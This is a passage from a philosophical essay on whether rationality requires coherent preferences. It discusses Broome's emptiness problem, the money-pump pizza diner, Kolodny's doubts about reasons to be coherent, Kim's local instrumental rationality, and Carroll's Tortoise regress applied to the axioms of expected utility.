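The diner might find the construction irrelevant. Suppose the waiter told the diner that they had lost nothing, because their utility function gives the highest value to paying a penny and getting the same slice back. The diner could answer that they had never wanted that. Another customer might make the same three swaps because they enjoy keeping the waiter busy. Someone who saw only the swaps couldn't tell the two customers apart, but the diner knows which one they are.

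### Broome's dilemma for Humeans

If people may treat any difference between outcomes as making them distinct, transitivity excludes no pattern of actual choices. Broome raised this worry about descriptions like Maurice's, asking, "Where will it all end?" Mamou calls it the emptiness problem.

Broome considered two solutions. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any number of outcomes, but requires people to be indifferent between two of them when there is no rational ground for a preference. If it is silly to worry about cowardice when choosing a holiday, Maurice's preferences are irrational under both solutions, because staying at home is either a single outcome or two that he must like equally.

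Both solutions involve judging particular preferences, which many defenders of decision theory thought they could avoid. They follow David Hume, who claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. An extreme Humean thinks rationality permits any preferences at all, while a moderate Humean thinks it requires only that our preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argued that the moderate Humean can't accept either solution, and so can't exclude any pattern of choices. She must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

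James Dreier and Philip Pettit proposed limits that a Humean might accept. Buchak sets their rules beside Broome's:

| Rule | When two outcomes count as different | When Maurice has two ways of staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Broome | It is rational to prefer one to the other | It is rational for him to care what he turned down |
| Dreier | The agent does prefer one to the other | He does care what he turned down |
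| Pettit | They differ in some property the agent wants or wants to avoid | Turning down the mountain has a property he cares about, such as cowardice |

Dreier suggested asking Maurice why he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. If he minds staying at home when he could have climbed, he is consistent. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed but doesn't care what the alternatives were, his preferences are irrational.

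To apply this test, Maurice has to compare options he could never choose between, such as staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down mountaineering. Broome calls preferences between such options non-practical. They matter because an observer who can attribute them at will can make anybody count as coherent.

Mamou objects that Dreier picks out the wrong comparison. As Mamou reads Dreier, Maurice is consistent if he would rather turn down Rome and stay at home than go mountaineering. Mamou then imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home, even if staying at home meant turning down Rome, so she fails the test even though her choices make perfect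 sense.

The objection works against that particular test, but not against the general rule in the table. Mauricette's special concern is about Rome, and she does prefer one way of visiting it to the other:

Rome (mountains on offer) ≻ mountains ≻ home ≻ Rome (home on offer).

Dreier only has to let people say which differences they care about. Mamou also objects that checking every such difference would be a lot of work. It would, but a person usually has to check only the options in an apparent circle of preferences.

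Broome could reply that the Humean still permits every pattern of choices, since any pattern would make sense given some possible person's concerns. That is correct, but a pattern that makes sense for somebody else may still be inconsistent for Maurice. Dreier and Pettit limit which choices can go with which concerns, and a Humean needs no other kind of limit.

Mamou defends the moderate Humean differently. He argues that decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is inconsistent if "home", "Rome" and "mountaineering" are a complete description, but not if they leave out cowardice. Maurice can't claim that the descriptions with and without cowardice are both complete. Mamou thinks the choice between them belongs to a separate theory of how to represent decisions. This protects the axioms from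 Broome's argument, but only by leaving open who decides which description is right.

### Looking back at what one turned down

Even when someone sincerely cares about a difference, including it in the outcome may undermine the reasons for accepting the axioms. For example, the usual defence of the mother who tossed a coin to decide who got a treat makes the fairness of the toss part of the outcome.

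Verbeek argues that consequentialists can't use this defence. Consequentialism, as he understands it, is only forward-looking, and it lets a consideration affect a choice only if it is relevant to what the agent values. Once the coin has landed, the toss is in the past, and the mother had no preference beforehand about which child should have the treat. She has to look back to give the toss any weight now, and a description that mentions fairness hides this backward-looking consideration in the outcome.

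Verbeek thinks these two principles are central to consequentialism but unacceptable as requirements of rationality, because they exclude guilt, disappointment and regret from deliberation. So he doesn't conclude that the mother is irrational.

Maurice seems to be in the same position. His week at home may include the same armchair and books whichever holiday he turned down. If he cares about which one he turned down, he isn't choosing only by what will happen afterwards.

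This creates a problem for some of the strongest arguments for expected utility. Hammond's argument about step-by-step choices assumes that agents care only about consequences, and the theorem about choosing a successor assumes that outcomes could follow any action. A defender who counts Maurice's cowardice as part of the outcome gives up one of these assumptions. If the defender doesn't count it, Maurice violates transitivity, but Maurice can reply that the description leaves out something he cares about.

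### Who decides which differences matter?

Broome's rule relies on a standard of what it is rational to care about. Bermúdez objects, as reported in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, that the rule can't be used to judge whether someone is rational, because to apply it we already have to know which preferences are rational. Maurice's case raises a further problem. Suppose an expert tells him that cowardice is irrelevant to choosing a holiday, so his preferences form a circle. If Maurice has thought about it carefully and still minds being a coward, nothing in his ends or beliefs supports the expert's verdict, and Bernard Williams would have called the accusation of irrationality a bluff.

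Sometimes the expert and the agent will agree. Maurice might realise that he was worried only about what his brother would think, and that his brother will never find out. Then he has his own reason to treat the two ways of staying at home alike.

When the agent's own concerns determine which differences between options matter, it can be easy to recognise a mistake caused by how the options are described. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, 400 people would die for certain under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die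 and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most people then chose the gamble.

The two pairs of programmes are the same. Someone who cares only about how many people live can see that they have ranked the same pair of options in opposite ways. To see this, they need only care about the 600 people and do some subtraction; they don't need to value coherence. But they can't work out from the mistake alone whether to gamble.

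It isn't always clear that two descriptions of the same event should have the same value. The philosopher Frederic Schick imagined a doctor operating on a patient who is also a murderer. The doctor gives different values to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". Both describe the same event, so the doctor breaks the rule that equivalent descriptions must have the same value. But each description brings out something the doctor cares about, and neither concern is a mistake. The doctor has reason to work out how much each concern matters in this operation.

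People can also deceive themselves about what they care about. Maurice might have invented his fear of cowardice after somebody pointed out the circle. Buchak observes that an agent can use a rule like Dreier's or Pettit's only as far as they can tell what is going on in their own mind. But Maurice can test himself by imagining that snow has closed the mountain for the season. If he would be relieved because he could stay at home without being a coward, then the difference matters to him and his preferences were never circular. If the snow would not change how he felt about staying at home, he does have circular preferences and can recognise this himself, though it is still an open question whether he has any reason to mind.

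## Is there a reason to be coherent as such?

Suppose Maurice imagines the mountain closed by snow and feels no relief. He then knows that his holiday preferences really are circular. If he never expects to meet a travel agent who could exploit him, does he have any reason to change them just because they are circular?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question about beliefs and intentions. They distinguish structural rationality, which means having attitudes that fit together, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief he has good reason to hold, but they could agree that he shouldn't hold both.

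A requirement of coherence relates attitudes to one another, whereas a reason supports a particular attitude or action. Reasons can also depend on facts the agent doesn't know. In one of John Broome's examples, the fish in front of Lois contains salmonella. That is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know about the salmonella, so eating the fish wouldn't make her irrational. Broome concludes that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind, and he identifies rationality with coherence. If rationality is coherence, it is an open question whether we have any reason to be rational, as Kiesewetter points out in *Review of Fitting Things Together*.

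### What transitivity forbids

There are two ways to turn transitivity into a requirement on the pizza diner.

Narrow scope: if onion ≻ pineapple and pineapple ≻ mushroom, then rationality requires that onion ≻ mushroom.

Wide scope: rationality requires that, if onion ≻ pineapple and pineapple ≻ mushroom, then onion ≻ mushroom.

The narrow version takes two of the diner's preferences as given and tells them to reverse the third, mushroom over onion. But it applies equally to any two of the three. Taking each pair in turn, it requires the diner to prefer onion to mushroom, pineapple to onion, and mushroom to pineapple. A diner who obeyed all three instructions would have a new circle running the other way:

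onion ≻ mushroom ≻ pineapple ≻ onion.

The wide version only forbids a combination. The diner can break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences, and can then satisfy transitivity by adopting the opposite preference. The requirement does not favour changing one preference over another.

Independence works the same way. It forbids combining a preference for the certain million with a preference for the long shot at five million, and a person can comply by changing either preference.

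Completeness is different because the owner of the Fabergé egg lacks a ranking of the egg and the album, but her attitudes don't clash. The nearest parallel for beliefs is a rule that people should believe whatever follows from what they already believe. Many philosophers reject this rule because nobody needs to fill their mind with trivial consequences, and some restrict it to questions the person cares about. But even the restricted rule applies only when something follows from the person's existing beliefs, and no ranking of the egg and the album follows from the owner's other preferences. So a reason to avoid clashes wouldn't be a reason for her to rank them.

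### Reasons from nowhere

Niko Kolodny argued in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) that there is no reason to comply with coherence requirements as such. In *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (2023), Daoust divides Kolodny's case into three objections.

The first is that people could give themselves reasons just by adopting an attitude, which philosophers call bootstrapping. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this would mean using a cleaver, but doesn't intend to use one, so Jo is incoherent. If a narrow-scope requirement gave people reasons, Jo would have a reason to use the cleaver simply because Jo had adopted a horrible plan. Darwall made a similar point about expected utility, that someone's credences and preferences may make one action the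 coherent choice without giving them any reason to do it.

Anyone who thinks that all reasons come from an agent's motives might accept this result about Jo. The parallel result for beliefs is harder to accept. Broome observed that if beliefs gave people reasons to believe what follows from them, believing something would itself be a reason to believe it, because every proposition implies itself.

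Broome and others avoid bootstrapping by giving the requirements wide scope, so that Jo can become coherent by abandoning the plan. But Joseph Raz argued that the problem returns if a reason to achieve something is also a reason to take any effective means to it. Intending to use the cleaver would be an effective way for Jo to become coherent, so Jo would have some reason to intend to use it. Kieran Setiya's version of the argument needs only the weaker principle that reasons carry over to necessary means. If Jo is psychologically unable to give up the plan, intending to use the cleaver is Jo's only way to become coherent. Broome and others reject these principles about means, at least in their general form.

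Setiya's argument matters for preferences because people often can't change their tastes at will. Suppose the diner can't help preferring onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom. A reason to be coherent would then become a reason to prefer onion to mushroom. This conclusion is harmless but odd, because the reason would exist only because the diner can't change two other preferences, and would have nothing to do with how onion and mushroom compare.

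### What could the reason be?

Kolodny's second objection is that it is hard to say what reason we have to be coherent. A perfectly coherent person can be wrong about everything, so coherence guarantees neither true beliefs nor good choices. Christine Korsgaard suggests that we need coherence to be agents at all, and Michael Bratman suggests that we need it to govern ourselves. Others suggest that it allows other people to interpret us.

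For any of these suggestions to work, coherence must always contribute to the proposed benefit, and there must always be a reason to want that benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has shown that any existing proposal meets both conditions. The diner is a good test of the first. Even with circular preferences about toppings, they can order dinner, keep appointments and make themselves understood by the waiter, so it would be hard to convince them that they were failing to govern themselves.

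Nicholas Southwood and others hold instead that the reason to be coherent doesn't derive from any other reason. They compare it to moral duty, which H. A. Prichard thought needed no justification from outside morality. Kolodny replies that aiming at coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic. John Brunero adds that the demand for coherence isn't self-evident in the way Prichard thought moral duties were. Even if Southwood is right, this answer is of little use to a diner who asks why they should care about coherence, because it only tells them that they should.

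It may be unfair to demand a single reason that covers every case. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) say in *Notes to Structural Rationality* that it would be enough if there were necessarily some reason or other for each thing coherence requires. This suits the axioms, since people might have one reason to satisfy transitivity and another to satisfy independence. But the reasons would have to apply in every case, and the risk of losing a penny doesn't apply to a diner who is never offered a swap.

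### Does coherence belong in deliberation?

The third objection is that coherence seems to have no place in good deliberation. Suppose the stallholder has conclusive evidence that it will rain, and therefore believes that it will. She might add that it would be incoherent not to believe it, given what she thinks of the evidence, but this gives her no further support for her belief. Alex Worsnip, who defends requirements of coherence, agrees that treating it as a second reason would be an illicit kind of "double-counting".

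The fact that two beliefs clash does not bear on whether either is true. In this way it is like an offer of money to believe something, which philosophers call a reason of the wrong kind because it shows at most that the belief would be useful to have. Kolodny denies that anyone can reason from this kind of consideration to a belief, and concludes that it is not a reason for belief at all. Other philosophers disagree, but they would still have to show that coherence is always useful or valuable.

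The diner has no evidence about toppings to count twice, so the first part of this objection doesn't affect them. The second part does, and it also affects the money pump. Losing a penny shows that different preferences would be useful, but it doesn't show that onion is better than mushroom. The diner can't come to like onion just to save a penny, in the same way that the stallholder can't come to expect rain just because somebody pays her to. The diner can, however, save the penny by refusing a swap.

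### Kolodny's explanation of the pressure

Even if there is no reason to be coherent as such, people feel that they ought to change something when they notice a clash. Kolodny explains this with what he calls the transparency account, which he shares with T. M. Scanlon. Way (2009), in *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, summarises the account in two claims. The first is that the only basic requirement of rationality is to do what you believe you have conclusive reason to do. The second is that for rationality to require something of you is just for you to believe that you have conclusive reason to do it.

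Suppose a man thinks the timetable proves that his train has gone, but still believes that he can catch it. He feels that he ought to give up the second belief. On Kolodny's account, he feels this because he thinks the evidence is conclusive, and not because he thinks he should be coherent. If he has misread the timetable, it gives him no reason to give up the belief, but he will still feel that it does. Kolodny therefore says that rationality is "only apparently normative". In a later paper, *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), he calls the idea that we must be coherent as such the "Myth of Formal Coherence".

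Coherence arguments can still be useful on this account. Pointing out the clash may remind the man of what he already thinks about the timetable. He can then recognise a reason, or at least what he takes to be one, without wanting to be coherent.

Jason Bridges responded in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that the account fails to explain why rationality should seem normative if it isn't. Another version of the paper, *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality*, also sketches a genuine normative role for rationality. Kolodny often describes a charge of irrationality as a statement about what somebody believes. Nadeem Hussain had earlier objected that we can agree that the man believes he has conclusive reason to give up hope and still ask whether he rationally ought to. To avoid this problem, Way restates the account as being about what a rational requirement is, not about what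 people mean when they call someone irrational.

Way prefers a rival account, on which rationality requires whatever you would have conclusive reason to do if your beliefs were true. Williams's man, who mistakes petrol for gin, can rationally take a sip because he believes the glass contains gin, and gin would give him a reason to drink. He doesn't need any opinion about his reasons. The account explains rationality through facts about reasons, even though the man has no actual reason to drink. Way admits that this simple version needs refining, because it implies that irrational beliefs can make an action rationally required.

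Neither account implies that anything is wrong with the diner, though. The diner's beliefs about the pizza may all be true, and the ingredients may give them no conclusive reason to prefer one topping to another.

### Has the diner missed a reason?

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord agree with Kolodny that there is no reason to be coherent as such, but they think incoherence is always a sign of some other failure. If someone believes that a shop is open and also that it is closed, their evidence can't adequately support both beliefs. An onlooker who knows nothing about the shop can tell that this person has responded badly to the evidence. Kiesewetter also counts only the reasons that the agent's evidence makes available, so the person should be in a position to find the mistake.

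But attitudes can clash even when each is permissible. Suppose you have good enough reasons to go to the supermarket but no obligation to go, and you know that going means getting on your bike. It is fine to intend to go, and it is also fine not to intend to get on your bike. If you do both, you are incoherent, but you haven't gone against any reason. Something similar could happen to the stallholder if her evidence permits any credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.61, and so any credence in dry weather from 0.39 to 0.4. Credences of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather would each be permissible, but they add up to 1.01.

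Lord argues that deciding to go to the supermarket changes your reasons, so getting on your bike is no longer optional. Kiesewetter argues that people who hold on to plans they won't carry out are likely to waste effort, so you have a decisive reason either to get on the bike or to give up the trip. As for the stallholder, one can deny that evidence ever permits several precise credences. Perhaps the stallholder should have an imprecise credence instead.

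These solutions don't help much with tastes. The diner is permitted to have each of the three preferences. Preferring one topping to another doesn't commit the diner to anything the way deciding to go shopping does, so it is hard to see how the preference could create a new reason. Kiesewetter's appeal to economy comes close to the money pump argument, since both are about waste. But a person with an unworkable plan is likely to waste effort on their own, whereas the diner wastes nothing until someone offers them a swap.

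### Ruling out combinations in advance

In *Fitting things together*, Worsnip (2021) argues that structural rationality is a separate kind of rationality that can't be reduced to responding to reasons, and that it applies to preferences and credences as well as to beliefs and intentions. He answers Kolodny's objection about deliberation by dividing deliberation into stages. People first identify their options, then weigh the reasons for and against each, and finally choose. On his view, coherence matters at the first stage. Someone planning a day can consider both going to the park and staying away as options, but they should treat "go to the park and don't go to the park" as off-limits. They never have to count coherence as a reason for one of the remaining options.

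For the diner, this would mean excluding circular preferences before comparing toppings. They could then adopt any of the six strict rankings. If they found no reason to favour one, they could pick one anyway, as a shopper picks one of several identical tins.

But the park example is persuasive partly because nobody can both go to the park and not go. The diner, though, has held all three preferences for years, so they need some explanation of why they should rule out that combination.

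Worsnip's account of what makes attitudes incoherent might provide a reason to be coherent as such. He proposes that people can't easily keep incoherent attitudes when they are fully aware of them, because part of having such attitudes is being disposed to revise them. If a man knows that he must get on his bike now to go shopping, doesn't intend to get on it, and feels no inclination to reconsider, we might doubt that he really intends to go shopping.

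The diner can try this test by writing down their three preferences and reading them over, but neither result would give them a reason to change. If they feel inclined to change one, they have learned something about themselves. If they don't, then on Worsnip's account either these were never really preferences or having all three was not incoherent.

Daoust suggests that coherence and reasons may be harder to separate than either Kolodny or Worsnip assumes. He uses Susan Haack's comparison between justifying beliefs and solving a crossword. How confident you should be in an answer depends on the clue and on how well the answer fits the words that cross it. Someone who notices that two answers don't fit has learned something about whether each is correct. So coherence can affect deliberation as part of the support for an answer, rather than as an extra consideration. Daoust argues only that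 anyone who denies coherence this role must make strong assumptions about evidence, not that Haack's theory is right.

The comparison works well for the mountaineer, who estimated how bad turning back would be and could check that estimate against her other judgements. The diner's tastes are more like a crossword grid without clues, where many sets of words would fit and none of them is the solution.

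### Judgements and bare tastes

A conclusion about intentions may not hold for the axioms. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) counts at least 25 proposed requirements of coherence and argues that nobody has found an account of what they have in common. The requirements come from different traditions. Transitivity, for example, comes from decision theory, while the rule against failing to intend what you believe you ought to do comes from Aristotelian ethics. Whether the conclusion extends to preferences depends largely on whether preferences rest on judgements about reasons.

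Mr. S., with his circular preferences among three professorships, does make such judgements. In effect, he thinks that each step up in title is worth more than $500 to him, and that the same two steps together are worth less than $1,000. These judgements can't all be true, so he has misjudged his reasons somewhere, and Kiesewetter and Lord's diagnosis fits him well. He can recognise this without caring about coherence, since he wants the job that suits him best and may be about to choose the wrong one. He can look for the mistake by asking himself how much a title is worth to him.

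Kolodny's account needs an extra step here. In each pair, Mr. S. prefers the job he thinks he has more reason to choose, so he is doing everything his beliefs about reasons require. He will feel pressure only when he infers from the first two judgements that he has more reason to choose the full professorship than the assistant one, and notices that he prefers the assistant one.

Frieda's preferences in the Allais case also rest on a judgement, but she may not have made a mistake. She thinks a small risk of winning nothing matters more when she could have a million for certain. If she came to believe that tickets 1 to 89 were irrelevant to her choice, she would think she had a reason to change one of her preferences, and Kolodny could explain the pressure she felt. Until then, she thinks her reasons support both preferences. Calling them incoherent doesn't give her a new argument for independence.

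Even the diner's preferences may rest on predictions they can check. If they prefer onion to pineapple because they think they will enjoy it more, and likewise for the other pairs, at least one of these predictions must be wrong, assuming that how much they enjoy each topping doesn't depend on the alternative. They could find out which by tasting the toppings.

But the diner's preferences may not rest on any such belief. They may just be inclined to choose as they do. In that case, Kiesewetter and Lord have no mistaken judgement to point to. The transparency account doesn't apply either, because the diner doesn't think they have conclusive reason to prefer any of the toppings. Kolodny can say that nothing is wrong if the circle doesn't bother them, but if it does, he has to trace their unease to something else they think they have reason to do, such as saving money.

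Someone who believes in requirements of coherence as such has to disagree, and many do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes circular preferences, whatever they are based on, among the plausible examples of structural irrationality. The diner's tastes may be irrational in this sense, but the diner could accept that and still ask why it is so bad to have irrational preferences about pizza.

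## Must an agent want to be coherent for the arguments to reach it?

Suppose the pizza diner takes a class in decision theory. They follow every proof, agree that no utilities fit their tastes, and can explain the waiter's money pump. Their tastes are still circular afterwards, and they don't mind.

The diner's teacher might wonder what the diner is missing. The diner may have overlooked that their circular preferences make them lose things they want. They may lack a taste for consistency. They may lack a way of reasoning, which no desire could replace. Or they may share an aim with every other agent and have failed to notice that circular preferences frustrate it. Only the explanation about taste implies that an agent must want to be coherent to have a reason to be.

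### Ends the agent already has

The forum post *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected utility maximiser. Such a person wants the future to turn out a certain way but needn't care about coherence. Thoma notes that people often read expected utility theory this way, as an account of taking appropriate means to one's ends, whatever they are.

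On this view, a diner who would rather have the penny has a reason not to pay to get back the slice they started with, even if the proofs don't persuade them, because Williams's internal reasons include ones that people don't recognise. But the teacher has to say what the diner is losing. If the diner loses only a penny a year, they may understand the argument perfectly and still have more important things to do. The post's claim is also about people who already have a consistent direction, and the diner's preferences about toppings don't have one.

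The philosopher Jean Hampton doubted that expected utility theory is just a theory of means and ends. In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, Hampton (1994) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern offered the theory to economists as a way to predict behaviour. Later writers turned it into an account of reason in two very different ways. David Gauthier held that reason's only role is instrumental and that the theory puts this idea into practice. Savage's work suggests that the theory is a formal description of reasoning, which doesn't depend on its usefulness for anyone's ends.

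If Gauthier is right, the teacher must find a goal of the diner's that the circular preferences frustrate. The teacher does not need to find one if Savage is right, but must then explain why the diner should care about the form of their own reasoning.

Hampton argued that the theory requires more than instrumental reason can provide. Advice to take the means to your ends doesn't help when your ends compete, so an instrumental theory must also specify how to act on many preferences at once. In a later chapter, *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998), she considers whether expected utility theory can do this as a "global" instrumental theory. She concludes that it fails because it is "too consequentialist". She notes that people consistently violate the axioms, and that some of the violations seem so reasonable that the theory looks wrong even as a standard.

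She may have in mind a case like this. Suppose a woman promised her father never to gamble with the family's money. Her bank offers her either $10,000 or a coin toss between $10,000 and $10,500, and she takes the $10,000. She prefers $10,500 to $10,000, so independence requires her to prefer an equal chance of $10,500 or $10,000 to an equal chance of $10,000 or $10,000. The first option is the coin toss and the second is a certain $10,000, but she prefers the second. She has broken the axiom by taking the only available means to one of her ends, keeping her promise.

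A defender can reply that the toss really leads to "$10,500 and a broken promise", but redescribing the outcome this way has the same drawbacks as it did for Maurice.

Hampton's objection seems right about independence. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, on which Frieda could pursue money sensibly without satisfying independence. Either of these women could understand the proofs and remain unmoved without having missed anything.

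### One decision at a time

In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Brian Kim asks how many of a person's preferences have to fit together. His evidence comes from experiments in which people seem to construct preferences on the spot.

In one of these, researchers asked college students to choose between two jobs that were otherwise identical:

| | Salary | Vacation |
|---|---|---|
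| Job A | $31,500 | 15 days |
| Job B | $36,500 | 5 days |

After some distractions, the students saw job A again, next to a job with 5 days of vacation and no salary filled in. They had to name the salary that would make the two jobs equally good. A student who answers $40,000 thinks job A is better than job B, because job B has the same short vacation and pays less than $40,000. Most students named a salary higher than job B's, although most had chosen job B.

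These students fail the traditional theory's standard because it assumes that everybody has one set of preferences for every decision. Kim replies that nobody could meet that standard. Any outcome might turn up in some decision, even owning a donkey in a blue hat, so a person would need a coherent ranking of complete descriptions of the world. Kim compares this to asking people to rank dog alarms that are too high-pitched for humans to hear by how startling they sound. People can't do this at all, so it would be silly to insist that their ranking be transitive.

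Even limiting the demand for coherence to whatever is relevant wouldn't help much. How you spend a weekend could affect your family, your work and people you have never met, and each effect could have further effects. So Kim limits the demand to the decision at hand and the goal a person adopts for it. Someone who wants to finish a marathon without lasting injury should prefer finishing in pain to dropping out in good health, and dropping out in good health to finishing with permanent damage. A runner with a different goal could rank these differently.

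This might seem too lenient. Kim imagines Steve, who has to choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If Steve's only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them. Kim answers that Steve chose his goal badly. If he had thought about which goal to adopt, he would have seen that one that also included avoiding pain was better by his own standards. Kim treats choosing a goal as a separate decision from choosing a bet, and people can also decide how to choose goals across many situations. The students with the job offers may have been reasonable in each task and still lacked a sensible strategy for evaluating jobs.

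On Kim's theory, the diner's circular preferences are a plain failure if all three toppings are on one menu and the diner has one goal. Kim says that when someone has circular preferences among London, Dubai and Singapore, it is hard to identify what values those preferences reveal. But if the diner wants something sweet at the first swap, something sharp at the second and something filling at the third, each choice may be perfectly rational.

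Kim mentions a real person who resembles the unmoved diner. In a published interview, a subject recognised some inconsistency between her preferences but refused to change them, apparently because she thought the two tasks had different aims. Kim also cites experiments in which Chu and Chu put people with reversed preferences through a money pump, and the reversals disappeared. Kim's explanation is that people who don't want to lose money then have to settle on one way of evaluating bets.

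Money seems to have made coherence "contagious" here, as Demski suggested it might. Kim argues convincingly that nobody can check all their preferences, but that does not excuse ignoring a conflict you have already noticed between two decisions. Whether the conflict matters depends on what you want from the decisions, and Kim leaves open whether it is reasonable to demand coherence across them.

### A taste for consistency

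Some people dislike contradicting themselves even when they lose nothing by it, so coherence is one of the things they want, along with things like money and food.

Suppose the diner develops this taste, and suppose each of their three preferences about toppings is worth a penny to them, in the sense that they would pay a penny for any of the swaps. They can break the circle only by giving up one of those preferences, which is a loss of a penny by their present tastes. If consistency is worth half a penny to them, they should keep the circle. If it is worth two pennies, they gain by any of three repairs:

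Drop onion over pineapple: 2 − 1 = 1

Drop pineapple over mushroom: 2 − 1 = 1

Drop mushroom over onion: 2 − 1 = 1

Their taste for consistency gives them a reason to change something, but no reason to drop one preference rather than another. If they cared least about having mushroom instead of onion, that preference would be the easiest to drop, but because they cared least about it, not because they wanted to be consistent. It would also be the easiest to drop for somebody with the same preferences who wanted to break the circle just to save time.

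Wanting to be consistent gives a person no reason to have a favourite topping, because someone who is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms. The diner probably won't become indifferent, but only because they like pizza and would lose three pennies' worth of preferences.

Savage's response to the Allais problem shows how a real person with this taste can decide what to change. He wrote that he wanted to use his axioms mainly to police his own decisions for consistency. When he first saw the problem, in a version with smaller prizes, he made the two choices most people make. He then set out the tickets in a table and asked himself what he would want if only the eleven that made a difference were in play. He found he would take the certain prize, so he changed his choice in the second pair to match. His concern for consistency led him to look again, but his attitude to the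 eleven tickets determined which choice he changed. Someone more willing to take risks could have followed the same steps and changed the first choice instead.

If coherence is only a taste, the arguments give no reason to be coherent to an agent who lacks that taste and loses nothing else they care about by being incoherent. Someone could try to persuade the agent to acquire it, but would have to appeal to other things the agent wants. The agent might not even admire the taste in others. Wanting coherence for its own sake struck Kolodny, for example, as a kind of fetish.

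A taste for consistency also doesn't guarantee consistent preferences. The diner might prefer being consistent to getting a free mint, getting the mint to having mushroom instead of onion, and having mushroom instead of onion to being consistent. The taste for consistency would then be part of a new circle. Adding a taste for avoiding such circles would help only if that taste weren't part of a circle too.

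### What the Tortoise wouldn't infer

Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described a similar problem in logic. In a dialogue published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, Achilles shows the Tortoise a short argument from Euclid. In essence, it is this:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.

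Z. So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, a thousand and one so far by the Tortoise's count.

The usual moral is that drawing a conclusion is different from accepting another premise. The Tortoise accepts plenty of premises but lacks the disposition to draw a conclusion from them, and nothing Achilles writes in the notebook can give him that disposition.

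James Dreier applied this to practical reasoning in a 1997 essay. His means/ends rule is, roughly, that if you want something and believe that an action will get it for you, you ought to do the action. Imagine a customer who wants a pizza and believes that she will get one by ordering, but isn't at all inclined to order. Giving her a further desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help. Ordering would then serve two of her ends, but she isn't moved by seeing that an action would serve her ends, so she still wouldn't order. Adding a third desire would fail for the same reason.

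Dreier concluded that the authority of the means/ends rule can't depend on a desire to follow it. He was sympathetic to Hume, whose followers usually trace reasons for action to desires, but he thought this rule was an exception because nobody could have any practical reasons without it. In other work, Hampton argued that people who reject moral reasons as mysterious because they don't depend on desires should find the means/ends rule equally mysterious.

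Someone can still have means-end reasoning as a goal. People who often fail to follow through on their plans may want to improve, and may ask a friend to nag them. But asking a friend is itself a means to an end, so the goal can help only someone who is already disposed to take means to their ends and wants to do so more reliably.

If the unmoved diner is like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts an argument's premises but won't draw its conclusion, another proof won't help, because it would only give them another premise to accept. But the diner would lack something that every reasoner needs, and never having wanted it would not excuse them.

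### Can Frieda simply decide to obey independence?

The diner doesn't behave much like the Tortoise, though. They order pizza when they are hungry, and they drew all the right conclusions in class. Carroll's regress supports the axioms only if an agent who lacks the disposition to satisfy one of them can't make up for it by wanting to satisfy it.

Frieda can make up for it. Suppose she acquires a strong enough desire to satisfy independence, and sees that choosing lottery D over lottery C in the second Allais problem would be one way to do so. She then chooses D, because she is good at taking means to her ends. Independence can be a goal for her, and no regress starts, because she can pursue it with an ability she already has.

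The same is true of completeness. The owner of the Fabergé egg could decide that she wanted a full ranking, toss a coin to settle whether the egg or the album comes first, and stick to the result, though this would be odd.

Transitivity is a harder case. The diner can decide to get rid of their circle by dropping one of the preferences in it, but they have to prefer having fewer circles to leaving things alone, and they have to settle on which preference to drop. If all their preferences went in circles, including their preferences between repairs, a wish to be coherent would help them no more than the extra desire helped the customer who wouldn't order. So the regress suggests that an agent needs some order in its preferences before it can want more order. It doesn't follow that all of its preferences must be ordered, and the diner's are circular only about pizza.

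A defender of expected utility could reply that nearly every action has an uncertain outcome. To take the means to your ends, you need some method for getting from your beliefs and desires to a choice under uncertainty, and you can't acquire one just by wanting it. That is right, but Frieda already has a method, which is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The regress shows that she must have some method, but not that it must be maximising expected utility.

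Logic has cases like this. Some mathematicians, called intuitionists, reject the principle that every statement is either true or false. They understand the classical proofs that use it but don't accept their conclusions. Unlike the Tortoise, they still draw inferences and prove theorems.

Maurice Allais was an unmoved agent of this kind. He understood the axioms as well as the people who defended them, and he still rejected independence. Kim quotes him as writing that the only criterion for the rationality of ends is "the condition of consistency". So Allais wanted people to be consistent but didn't believe independence was part of consistency. It would be hard to argue that he lacked either a desire for coherence or the ability to reason.

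### Making sense to oneself

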